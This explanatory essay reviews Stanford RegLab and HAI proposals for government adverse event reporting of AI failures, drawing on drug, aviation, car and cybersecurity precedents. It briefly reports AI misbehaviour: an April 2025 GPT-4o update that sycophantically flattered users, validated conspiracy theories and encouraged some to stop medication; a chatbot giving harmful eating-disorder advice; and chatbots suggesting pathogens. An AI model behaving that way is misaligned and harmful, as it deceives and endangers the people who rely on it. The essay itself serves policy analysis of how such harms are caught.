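# Adverse Event Reporting for AI: The Stanford RegLab and HAI Proposals

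## Reporting systems before AI: drugs, aviation, cars and computer networks

Daniel E. Ho is a law professor at Stanford University, where he directs the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), a group that works with government agencies on data and AI. He is also a senior fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Since 2023 he and his co-authors have argued that governments should collect reports of failures in AI systems after their release, as they already do for drugs, aircraft and cyberattacks.

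An adverse event is a harm, failure or malfunction linked to a product in use. The product need not be proven to be the cause. For example, a patient falling ill after taking a pill can count even if nobody has shown that the pill was to blame. Some systems also count near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. An adverse event reporting system, run by or with a government, collects specified information about such events from people or firms that are required or allowed to report them. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025), which Ho co-wrote, divides the design of such a system into six choices: which events count, what a report contains, who files it, when it is due, who can see it, and what penalties or protections apply.

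Products that are tested before release still need reporting systems, partly because trials can be too small to reveal rare harms. Suppose a drug harms one patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 patients has roughly a three-in-four chance of missing the harm entirely, but once millions of people take the drug, there will be hundreds of cases. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) counted drugs in the world literature that were withdrawn after reaching the market. The other reason is information asymmetry, which means that developers know more about a product's risks than regulators do. A duty to report gives regulators some of that knowledge.

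Reporting is a form of passive surveillance, in which the agency waits for reports to arrive. In active surveillance, analysts look for problems themselves, for instance by searching health records for vaccinated patients who later fell ill, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) does through its Vaccine Safety Datalink. Gailmard and colleagues define reporting systems as passive, yet they include the Datalink among their eleven examples. They also cite the more than 25 million software vulnerabilities that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) identified and helped to fix through a program that monitors federal networks. Those results are good, but they come from active surveillance and so provide little evidence of how well passive reporting works.

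### Drugs and vaccines

The American system of drug regulation grew out of a mass poisoning. In 1937 a company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug dissolved in a toxic solvent, without safety testing, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to produce evidence of safety before selling a drug. The duty to report came with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which required companies to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about adverse reactions and to show that their drugs worked.

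The reports go into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), a database with data since 1969, according to FDA slides. Manufacturers must report reactions, and have 15 days to do so if a reaction is serious and not listed on the drug's label. Doctors, pharmacists and patients can report voluntarily, using forms from a program called MedWatch. Reporting that is mandatory for some parties or events and voluntary for the rest is usually called hybrid reporting. Healthcare providers who report voluntarily are shielded from civil liability. Clinical reviewers at the FDA then assess the reports. If they find a real problem, the agency can change the drug's label, restrict its use or, rarely, remove it from the market, according to NCATS's *Assist With Monitoring Safety*, a guide from the US National Institutes of Health.

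By March 11, 2026, the database held 32,815,201 reports, of which 2,899,382 involved a death, according to *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System* (2026). About half the reports came from health professionals and nearly all the rest from consumers. That same day, the agency launched a successor to FAERS, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, according to Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Launches Unified Adverse Event Monitoring System to Enhance Transparency and Efficiency* (2026). Until then, the FDA had processed about 6 million reports a year, for all kinds of products, in seven separate databases that cost about $37 million a year to run. That is cheap, at a little over $6 a report, but it covers the databases and presumably not all the expert time spent judging what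 the reports mean.

Vaccines have their own system, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs jointly with the CDC and now also displays in AEMS. Anyone can file a report, including patients, parents, clinicians and manufacturers, even if the vaccine could not plausibly have caused the event, according to *Reports of Guillain-Barré Syndrome After COVID-19 Vaccination in the United States*. A trained coder then translates each report into standard medical terms, using any medical records that staff obtain in follow-up. Reporting is mostly voluntary, although emergency authorizations have required providers to report some events.

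### Aviation and cars

The law requires drug companies to report adverse events. Aviation also has a voluntary system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which encourages pilots to report incidents that often nobody else would know about, such as nearly landing on the wrong runway. It is confidential and covers near misses and other safety incidents. NASA runs it for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and releases reports only after removing identities. Gailmard and colleagues note that, in return, reporters are protected from civil liability and from FAA enforcement, including suspension of their flying certificates. Pilots must file within ten days to be protected, and deliberate violations, crimes and accidents are not covered. A rule like this, which protects people who report promptly and honestly from some penalties or lawsuits, is called a safe harbor.

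The reports go to NASA, which cannot fine anyone. This matters because people will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may punish them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries and concluded that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because the two goals require conflicting designs. Aviation handles this with many channels. The FAA alone has at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of workers, including dispatchers, flight attendants and technicians. Transport also has boards that investigate the root causes of accidents, and Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, attribute much of the usefulness of transport reporting to these boards.

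In the car industry, manufacturers do the reporting. A 1974 amendment to federal safety law required them to report defects that endanger safety. Congress passed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act in 2000, after tread failures on Firestone tires caused a string of fatal crashes, many of them in Ford Explorers. The act created Early Warning Reporting, under which manufacturers send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) batches of information, normally once a quarter, on possible defects and on injuries and deaths linked to their vehicles. This is meant to let the agency spot a cluster of claims about one component before the manufacturer has admitted to a defect. NHTSA later ordered developers of automated driving systems to submit crash data within one day.

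### Computer networks

Cybersecurity reporting began as voluntary and has since moved toward being mandatory. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the early internet, including machines at military sites and research universities. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) responded by setting up the Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center (CERT/CC) with Carnegie Mellon University. Anyone who finds a security flaw can report it to the center, which works with the software's maker on a fix, and the public learns of the flaw afterward. The law doesn't require anyone to report and, according to Gailmard and colleagues, doesn't protect those who do from liability. Through the center, the government paid for expertise it lacked, and the center has since handled thousands of vulnerabilities.

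Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about computer break-ins. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022, is meant to make them report. Covered organizations in 16 sectors, such as energy and finance, will have to report a qualifying incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) cites a security executive's estimate that the law covers about 316,000 organizations. The law exempts reports from freedom-of-information requests and bars their use as evidence in enforcement actions. These protections don't extend to the underlying incident, and CISA can subpoena an organization that doesn't report.

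None of this is in force yet. The law that Gailmard and colleagues offer as a model of hybrid reporting is more than four years old and has not yet produced any mandatory reports. CISA proposed its rule in April 2024 and missed both the statutory deadline of October 2025 and a later target of May 2026. The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026 and was still pending on November 10, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA. Much of the delay comes from a dispute over scope. Companies objected to the number of firms covered and to a definition of "incident" so broad that, they said, it would flood CISA with trivial reports, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*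 (2026). The companies have an obvious interest in saying so, but Gailmard and colleagues, who want more reporting, give much the same warning about broad criteria.

### From reports to a signal

Nobody can spot a pattern by reading 32 million drug reports, so analysts begin by counting. A standard tool is the proportional reporting ratio. It takes the share of one drug's reports that mention a given reaction and divides it by the share for all other drugs. Here is an invented case:

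| | Reports of liver failure | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| This drug | 20 | 400 | 5% |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |

The ratio is 5% ÷ 1% = 5. If the drug's reports had mentioned liver failure at the same rate as reports on other drugs, about 4 of the 400 would have mentioned it, but 20 did.

González Mariño (2026), in *Association of Guillain–Barré Syndrome With Nonavalent Human Papillomavirus Vaccine*, searched VAERS for a link between a vaccine and a rare nerve disorder, and set three conditions for treating a result as a possible concern: a ratio of at least 2, at least 3 cases, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. (Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from what chance alone would produce; above about 4, chance is a poor explanation.) The invented drug has a chi-squared value of about 59, so it passes easily. A human reviewer would then read the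 20 reports and check what else those patients were taking.

The ratio is appealing because it needs only the reports, but anything that affects who reports will also change the result. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* lists several such biases. Reports jump after publicity about a reaction, and they tend to be high just after a drug's launch and then decline. Reports about another drug can also mask a signal. If a different drug makes the news for liver failure and adds 4,000 such reports to the comparison group, the share for all other drugs becomes 5,000 out of 104,000, or 4.8%. The ratio for the first drug then falls from 5 to about 1.04, which hides the signal even though nothing about that drug has changed.

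The ratio also doesn't measure risk. It can show that liver failure takes up an unusual share of a drug's reports, but not how many patients suffer it. Estimating that requires the base rate, which is how often people use the product. Suppose one product has 40 reports from 10 million uses and another has 60 reports from 100 million uses. The first has fewer reports, but its rate is 4 per million uses and the second's is 0.6, so the first's reporting rate is almost seven times higher. FAERS contains no usage figures, and the FDA warned on its public dashboard that the reports cannot establish how often an event occurs.

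### What the systems catch and what they miss

Even when the number of uses is known, dividing reports by uses understates how often adverse events happen, because most are never reported. The standard evidence is a systematic review by Hazell and Shakir (2006), *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*. It covers 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. The median share that had not was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Most serious reactions also went unreported. In general practice, the median was 80% for serious reactions, compared with 95% for all reactions. In the hospital studies that looked at serious reactions, it was still 95%.

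The review is twenty years old and its studies varied in method and setting, so the 94% figure may not hold for other times and places. No later review has clearly replaced it. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, which covers reports from 2012 to 2021, calls the true extent of under-reporting unknown and relies on a 2006 estimate that only 5% to 10% of reactions are reported. Legally requiring manufacturers to report reactions does not solve the problem, because a company cannot pass on what no doctor has told it.

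The spread in underreporting rates may matter more than the median. If 82% of events go unreported for the product with 40 reports and 98% for the one with 60, the first had about 222 real events, or 22 per million uses, and the second had 3,000, or 30 per million. The second product now looks worse again. A regulator comparing two products therefore needs to know how often people use each one and how likely they are to report an event, and that likelihood is usually a guess.

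Under-reporting on this scale can be avoided. Wei and Heim cite a study by Dolbeer (2015), which estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. At least ten other systems feed reports into the main one, so an event that one person fails to report may still arrive from another source. Aviation events are also slightly easier to report, because a goose in an engine is hard to overlook, whereas a drug reaction often looks like ordinary illness. AI reporting will probably work best for failures that are obvious when they happen.

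The reports that do arrive vary a lot in quality. *Post-licensure safety surveillance of 9-valent human papillomavirus vaccine* examined VAERS reports from 2014 to 2024 on the same vaccine and nerve disorder that González Mariño studied, and found 42 possible cases. On review, 28 of these reports either lacked the information needed to decide or did not fit the diagnostic criteria. The paper's text counts 7 of the other 14 as confirmed, though its breakdown by level of certainty adds up to 10.

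Yet VAERS seems to serve its main purpose, which is to flag possible safety problems. According to *Anaphylactic Reactions to COVID-19 Vaccines*, it has been about as sensitive as other surveillance systems in detecting anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) and Guillain-Barré syndrome (a nerve disorder). The paper also found that anaphylaxis rates estimated from VAERS and a second large database agreed well with rates from population data. Both conditions are easy to notice, and COVID-19 vaccines were under unusual scrutiny, so this is close to a best case for passive reporting.

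The evidence for ASRS is weaker. Gailmard and colleagues plausibly credit its anonymity and protections with significantly improving aviation's safety culture, but they don't estimate how many accidents it prevented. They also describe RADAR (Research on Adverse Drug Events and Reports), a partnership of academics and regulators that has done its own investigations of suspicious drug cases since 1998. RADAR has found harmful reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that were missed both in clinical trials and by passive surveillance, which relies on submitted reports. Some of those findings led to changes in the drugs' labels.

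## The first proposal, 2023 to 2024: learn about the risks before choosing the regulation

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. He wanted safety standards, independent audits and a new agency to license the development of advanced AI systems. Senator Lindsey Graham supported "an agency that issues a license and can take it away", and he and Senator Elizabeth Warren later proposed a commission with licensing powers over the dominant technology platforms. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing and registration for advanced or high-risk models, as well as audits, public disclosures and an independent oversight body.

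Ho and ten co-authors, most of them also at Stanford, thought this was premature. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief published that November, argued that the government should first learn more about the risks. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) gave the full argument in The George Washington Law Review.

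### Two ways for a rule to go wrong

The titles play on a term from AI safety. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues something other than what people want from it, and Guha and colleagues think regulations can be misaligned too.

They call one form of it regulatory mismatch, or vertical misalignment, in which a rule doesn't reduce the harm it targets or leads to behavior that defeats its purpose. Their example is the "80 percent rule" in US employment guidance, which treats selecting a protected group at less than 80% of the majority group's rate as evidence of discrimination. An employer that hires half of its white applicants, for example, should hire at least 40% of its Black applicants. Companies have turned this rule of thumb into a target for hiring algorithms, commonly by deleting any data that correlate strongly with race or sex. If the deleted data included the best predictor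 of job performance, the algorithm passes the test but predicts everyone's performance less accurately.

The other form is value conflict, or horizontal misalignment, between two worthwhile goals. An agency that wants to know whether a program treats racial groups equally needs data on race, but the Privacy Act of 1974 pushes agencies to collect as little personal data as possible. When an executive order required federal agencies to assess racial equity, 21 of 25 reported data problems that hindered the work.

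### Four popular proposals and their obstacles

Guha and colleagues apply this test to disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing.

Disclosure rules require developers or users of AI to tell the public about their systems. They are fairly easy to set up because the companies collect and publish the information themselves. The main obstacle is that some of the information may not exist. For example, a rule might require the reasons for a model's prediction, but researchers don't agree on how to explain one. Regulators also need enough expertise to know what to ask for and to check the answers.

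Under registration, companies give information to the government instead, but it is hard to decide which models to cover. Many proposals use a threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training. A developer could get around the threshold by training several models just below it and combining their outputs, and some small models are risky anyway.

Licensing requires a company to get approval before it develops or releases a system. It would need a dedicated agency, eligibility criteria and standards for testing models before release, which would take months or years to create. It's hard to set one safety standard for a model that people will use for thousands of purposes. Licensing would also burden small developers the most, so the large companies calling for it might benefit.

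Auditing requires someone to verify that a system complies with a law or standard. No federal agency had the resources to do this, so the work would fall to private auditors. If the audited company pays them and the standards are vague, they may approve the system without properly checking it.

A shortage of people underlies all four. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government in 2022. A new AI agency would have to recruit from the same small pool, and take over powers from, or coordinate with, at least eight existing agencies, from the FDA (medical devices) to the Department of Transportation (self-driving cars). These obstacles are serious, but most could be overcome with money and time, so they are a better argument for delaying licensing than for rejecting it.

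### The bioweapons example

The article's main example of mismatch is the fear that chatbots would help people make biological weapons. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots for help causing a pandemic. The researchers reported that the chatbots had suggested possible pathogens and ways to obtain them. The study got a lot of press and contributed to calls to restrict large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots.

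Guha and colleagues responded with an appendix comparing ChatGPT with Wikipedia. They found that browsing Wikipedia gave pointers substantially similar to those in the MIT study, and argued that it was therefore unclear how much risk the models added. Restricting them might also achieve little, since an attacker could switch to a smaller or proprietary model. An attacker would still need a laboratory and raw materials, so tighter control of those might work better.

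This judgment was about 2023 models, and it was limited even then, because comparing two sets of information doesn't show whether a beginner gets further with a chatbot, which can answer follow-up questions, than with an encyclopedia. It also looks weaker now. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. The argument for controlling laboratories still holds, and so does the broader argument for gathering information, since a regulator that had fixed its view of the risk in 2023 would have been out of date within two years.

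### From missing information to reporting

Regulators must know something about a harm to write a rule that fits it. In 2023 a few companies held most of that knowledge, so legislators depended on the industry they meant to regulate. The government had too few experts to close this gap by testing every model itself. With adverse event reporting, it would learn about problems other people had already seen, including failures that no regulator had thought to look for. It could then choose a remedy to suit the problem.

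Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* presents social media as a warning of what happens without systematic monitoring and reporting of harms. Platforms had no duty to do either, and policymakers were largely unaware of the risks until crises emerged, such as harm to users' mental health.

Guha and colleagues wanted both mandatory and voluntary reports, on events ranging from a medical system's misdiagnosis to a model's generation of biological pathogens. The agency in charge would send each report to whichever existing agency could act on it. A misdiagnosis, for example, might go to the FDA. If no agency could act, the report would have exposed a gap in the law. In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association took down a chatbot, Tessa, after the chatbot reportedly gave advice that could harm people with eating disorders. Dixon and Frase cite this as a typical AI incident, but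 it isn't obvious which agency should have handled it.

The brief's other recommendations cover what reports leave out. Private auditors would verify companies' claims, and the government would oversee those auditors, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the auditors of listed companies. Congress would strengthen existing agencies instead of creating a "super-regulator", and policymakers rather than engineers would settle conflicts between values. If an agency received a report about one model, a light form of registration would help it work out which other models might have the same flaw. This would require much less of companies than the registration schemes the brief criticizes, but someone would still have to decide which models to register.

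Reporting mostly begins after a model is released, a drawback that licensing avoids. That is tolerable if the harm is a bad answer that a company can correct, but much less so if it is a pandemic. Reports of near misses would help, such as a user reporting a model's dangerous instructions before anyone acts on them, but the worst risks would still require testing before release.

### How much capacity does reporting need?

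Guha and colleagues write that reporting would take "relatively few technical and institutional resources". This is plausible for collecting reports, since the FDA's databases cost only a little over $6 per report, but interpreting the reports is more expensive.

As with drugs and vaccines, some reports will be incomplete or implausible. Reports also lack a control group, a limitation noted in the minutes of a federal vaccine commission (US Health Resources and Services Administration [HRSA], 2024). Staff therefore still have to work out whether the product caused the event.

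Suppose an AI reporting system received 100,000 reports a year and each took half an hour to read and sort. That would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 full-time staff working 1,800 hours a year. If one report in a hundred needed 80 hours of investigation, that would add 80,000 hours, or about 44 more people. A staff of 72 is small for a federal agency, but many of them would need to understand AI systems well, and the authors themselves object to the other proposals because government can't find such people.

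There is also some evidence that reporting is useful because of the follow-up. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) reports that incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow. It also credits investigations by transport safety boards with sharp falls in deaths, but only in high-income countries. One likely reason for the difference is that richer governments can afford to investigate and act, though rich and poor countries differ in many other ways.

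Deciding what to collect also takes capacity. The brief cites CISA's reporting system as proof that reporting works, yet CISA has spent more than four years on the rule for its mandatory scheme, partly because of a dispute over scope. An AI system covering everything from misdiagnoses to pathogens would invite the same dispute. Reporting would still take less capacity than licensing, which would need experts to assess models before release as well as supervise them afterward, but an agency couldn't run a useful reporting system with the staff it already has.

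### The National AI Advisory Committee

In the same month as the brief, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) made a similar proposal in a recommendation titled *Improve Monitoring of Emerging Risks from AI through Adverse Event Reporting*. NAIAC is a federal committee that advises the president and the National AI Initiative Office. According to its *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024), the committee asked the federal government to pilot a system that would let developers, deployers (organizations that put AI systems to use) and users report harmful events after deployment. Its reason was that the risks of advanced models "are not well understood".

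The summary names no agency to run the pilot and mentions no duty to report, so it is more modest than the brief, which called for some mandatory reports. NAIAC came closer to naming an agency a month later, when *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) suggested that the new institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, explore a "safe harbor" or "test bed" for sharing information, including information about adverse events.

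Ho sat on the committee from April 2022 to April 2025 and co-chaired its working group on rights, trust and safety, according to NAIAC (2025). The committee's summary doesn't identify who drafted the recommendation. Guha and colleagues disclose that one of them drafted a different document, an earlier committee guide to regulating AI. That was probably Ho, the only one of the eleven on the committee's membership list. The committee also included a co-founder of Anthropic and executives from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so the recommendation didn't come from academics alone.

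The proposal seems to have had little immediate effect on policy. In May 2024 the committee published a list of its ideas that the White House had taken up, such as appointing a chief AI officer in each agency. Adverse event reporting was not on the list. Researchers did notice the proposal, and Wei and Heim cite the committee on using incident reports to identify new risks.

### Georgetown's hybrid scheme

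In March 2024, Dixon and Frase published a scheme at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Like the Stanford group, they wanted hybrid reporting, but they added a separate "citizen reporting" channel for the public, journalists and watchdog groups. All reports would go to a body independent of the company involved.

Their starting point was the weakness of what already existed. Two volunteer projects were trying to record AI incidents of every kind. One, the AI Incident Database, held 547 incidents by September 2023, and the other had more than 1,100 entries. Both relied on people submitting media coverage, so they were likely to miss any harm that no journalist had noticed. They also classified harms differently, which made their data hard to combine. (Frase served on the board of the organization that oversees the AI Incident Database, so she knew these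 problems at first hand.)

To avoid repeating this across government, Dixon and Frase proposed that one federal authority set minimum requirements for reports, which each agency could adapt to its own field. They drew this lesson from hospital reporting in the United States, where states had adopted a common list of serious medical events in different ways, leaving researchers without comparable national data. They also suggested looking into an AI equivalent of the flight recorder, which might save a snapshot of a model's technical data when something goes wrong. Companies could object that this would expose trade secrets or create security problems.

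The biggest difference from the Stanford proposal is who follows up on reports. Guha and colleagues would send them to existing agencies, whereas Dixon and Frase wanted a new, independent agency to investigate the causes of significant incidents and recommend safety rules. A new agency is better for incidents like Tessa's that no existing agency is clearly responsible for. The objection to a super-regulator also mostly doesn't apply, because an agency that only investigates and recommends doesn't need to take over other agencies' powers. It would still compete for the same scarce experts. Dixon and Frase left several questions for a later paper, including which incidents to report, what data to collect and how to share it.

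## The full design, 2025

In 2025 the Stanford group took up the questions that Dixon and Frase had left open. Gailmard, Spence and Ho made the general case in a brief that Stanford HAI published on June 30. They argued that the most serious risks of advanced AI often appear only after release, and that a reporting system could start small and grow, and would not necessarily need a new agency or a large budget. In October they and Christie Lawrence published the detailed design as a conference paper.

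Gailmard and colleagues see four obstacles to regulating AI in the United States. First, nobody knows all the risks. Some are "known unknowns", such as how a model will behave in a clinic, and others are "unknown unknowns", such as abilities and uses that nobody has thought of. Second, companies know more than regulators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned publicly in 2023 that AI could make biological attacks easier, but the internal studies behind the warning stayed private. Third, the politics are difficult, because companies may fight regulation or lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Fourth, regulators lack money. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while Amazon alone invested $4 billion in Anthropic.

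Reporting would help most with the missing knowledge and probably less with the politics, since a company that dislikes regulation will also dislike a public list of its failures.

The authors reviewed 21 studies of US reporting systems in public health, transport and digital safety to choose the design's five features. They then looked for those features in 11 existing systems.

### One wrong dose, from report to remedy

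An invented case shows how the features fit together. A software company builds a dosing tool for hospitals on a general-purpose model from a large AI developer. A doctor asks the tool about methotrexate, an arthritis drug that patients take once a week. The tool recommends giving the weekly dose every day, nobody notices, and the patient ends up in intensive care. At another hospital the tool makes the same mistake, but a pharmacist catches it.

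Gailmard and colleagues would begin with a narrow set of severe events: safety-critical failures, security breaches and "emergent malicious behavior". They argue that broad criteria overwhelm an agency with minor reports and hide the real threats. They cite as precedent the FDA's Sentinel Initiative, which started with a few kinds of adverse event and expanded as its infrastructure matured. The intensive-care case would almost certainly qualify. The pharmacist's catch is a near miss, so it would probably fall outside the mandatory list.

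Developers would have to report because they know most about how their models work and fail. Companies that build on the models, and users, could report voluntarily. The precedent is the FDA's Medical Device Reporting program, which requires reports from manufacturers, importers and facilities that use devices, such as hospitals, and accepts voluntary reports from clinicians and patients.

In the dosing case, this split puts the duty to report on the developer, which may never learn that a patient fell ill, and not on the hospital, which knows. The FDA's program avoids this by covering hospitals too, so the hospital may already have to report if the dosing tool legally counts as a medical device. A reporting system for AI should probably copy this part of the FDA's program, at least for severe harm.

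The design also includes a safe harbor. A company that reported promptly and openly would avoid punitive enforcement unless it had been willfully negligent or committed misconduct. Some reporters could remain anonymous, and participants might receive benefits such as pooled industry data or technical support. Aviation's ASRS is the model here. The paper proposes no penalty for developers that fail to report, which is strange because part of the system is mandatory.

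As in the group's 2023 proposal, a central office would pass each report to the agency that could act on it, in this case the FDA. Other companies using the same model could receive an anonymized warning, and researchers could search the public data, as they do with FAERS. Gailmard and colleagues also want universities to help with the analysis, as academics did in RADAR, the partnership that investigated suspicious drug reactions. In the dosing case, a university team might repeat the doctor's question with other drugs and find that the model gets many weekly doses wrong, which no one could learn from the hospital's report alone.

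The last feature is continuous evaluation, which means revising the rules as evidence comes in. Legislators could give the rules an expiry date, require periodic reviews or let the agency amend the list itself. California has amended its data-breach law several times, for example to cover biometric identifiers. If volunteers reported many dosing errors that pharmacists had caught, the agency could require reports of such errors. The developer could add drugs taken weekly to its tests before releasing another model.

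Gailmard and colleagues leave open two of the six choices that any reporting system involves. They recommend neither a deadline for reports nor a list of what reports should contain. Wei and Heim suggest reporting severe incidents in phases, with a short notice soon after discovery and the findings later. The hospital could then file the notice before anyone knew whether the model, the tool or the doctor's question had caused the error.

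### The California report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), published about two weeks before the brief, gave much the same advice to Governor Gavin Newsom, who had requested the report in September 2024. Its chapter on adverse events recommends covering a tightly defined set of harms at first, with regular reviews, and combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. Agencies with the relevant expertise would receive the reports and use their existing powers where possible. The report doesn't argue for or against any particular bill.

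The agreement isn't independent support for the Stanford design, because Ho was a senior advisor to the California report and Gailmard and Spence belonged to its writing and editing group. According to a footnote, some of its authors also wrote NAIAC's 2023 recommendation on adverse event reporting, presumably including Ho, who sat on that committee.

The report suggests that developers could be exempt from mandatory reporting if they test a model sufficiently before release and publish a summary of the results. This would weaken the system, because the main argument for reporting is that tests before release miss problems. A drug company must report serious reactions however good its trials were, and the same should apply to AI developers.

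Bommasani and colleagues also list limited cost as a benefit of reporting, partly because companies pay only when something goes wrong, yet they cite an estimate that running CISA's mandatory cyber reporting would cost billions of dollars over ten years. Easterly (2024), in *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency*, asked Congress for $116 million for that scheme in a single year, before the agency had received any mandatory reports. That is more than eleven times the AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget. An AI scheme limited to a few large developers would cost much less, but one that included every hospital and software company might not.

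### Can a narrow list catch surprises?

Gailmard and colleagues want to discover unknown unknowns, yet they would have regulators define the reportable events in advance. This can work if the events are defined by outcome, such as death or serious injury, because such a definition can cover harm from any cause. The methotrexate case would then count even if nobody had foreseen that kind of error. Bommasani and colleagues favor outcomes for this reason. A list of causes, such as a model giving instructions for making a pathogen, covers only what its drafters imagined. The examples in the Stanford paper include both causes and outcomes.

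Even a list of outcomes can miss a new kind of harm, or one that nobody has yet tied to an injury. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained online that the updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. It validated conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week after the complaints began. A rule limited to deaths and serious injuries might not have required any report of this behavior.

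Narrow definitions also create loopholes. Wei and Heim describe research on state data-breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies didn't report breaches in which thieves had taken both the data and the decryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

The voluntary channel is meant to catch what the list leaves out, including near misses, which are far more common than disasters. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, about 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. But people who report voluntarily may not report to the government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim also cite, consumers who had problems with products reported them to a retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% and to a government agency only 10%.

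So an AI user who notices something odd will probably tell the company, if anyone. The company would have to report only severe events, so it could keep the odd but minor complaints in its files, even though they may be the best place to find an unknown unknown. Car companies have a broader duty. Their Early Warning Reporting to NHTSA must include communications from customers, according to a notice in the Federal Register. Requiring AI developers to submit regular totals of user complaints, sorted by type, would close much of the gap, but the Stanford paper doesn't propose this.

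*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process in which people report their experiences with one specific AI system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action. The administrator could be the developer, an outside body or an organization that uses the system. In one example, a hospital finds that its AI note-taking tool repeatedly makes errors in visits about pregnancy complications, though each error might have looked trivial alone. The hospital alerts the company and gives its maternity staff temporary guidance, without having to wait for a regulator.

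Dai and colleagues contrast two US systems to show why combining reports matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank or lender concerned, which must respond. This may help the individual customer, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from the complaints as a whole. VAERS staff, by contrast, look for vaccines with unusually many reports of a given reaction. When doctors noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the added risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues think sorting the reports by age and sex from the start would have revealed this sooner.

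Dai and colleagues suspect that the sycophancy complaints worked because Twitter's likes and reposts were a crude way of combining reports. Around the same time, people on Reddit described how ChatGPT seemed to have drawn their partners or relatives into "spiritual delusions", and OpenAI took no comparable public action. They speculate that Reddit's focus on individual stories may be part of the reason. That problem was also harder to fix than a bad update. Failures are more likely to spread on social media if they are funny or shocking and affect many people. The wrong methotrexate dose doesn't fit that description, so catching it would require a formal reporting system.

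### How good is the evidence?

The 21 studies and 11 systems show that the five features are workable. They are weaker evidence that the features make a system succeed, because the paper doesn't compare successful systems with failed ones. The table of 11 systems covers only three features: who must report, what liability protection they get, and whether the public can see the data. One entry, the AI Incident Database, has no government operator, although the paper defines reporting systems as run by or with governments.

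Two other entries conflict with official sources. The table calls VAERS voluntary, apart from some mandates on providers under emergency use, but according to the VAERS website, manufacturers must report every adverse event that comes to their attention and health professionals must report certain ones. NCDHHS, North Carolina's health department, says a 1986 federal law requires both groups to report specific events after routine vaccines. VAERS therefore combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, which makes it a better precedent for the authors' proposal than they realized.

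The table also lists autonomous vehicle safety as the subject of Early Warning Reporting. NHTSA's *Manufacturer Portal Training* (2020) lists much broader categories, including ordinary cars, motorcycles, trailers, child seats and tires. The error may come from confusing Early Warning Reporting with NHTSA's separate order on crashes involving automated driving. It doesn't affect the paper's argument, but the table needs checking before anyone copies it into a policy memo.

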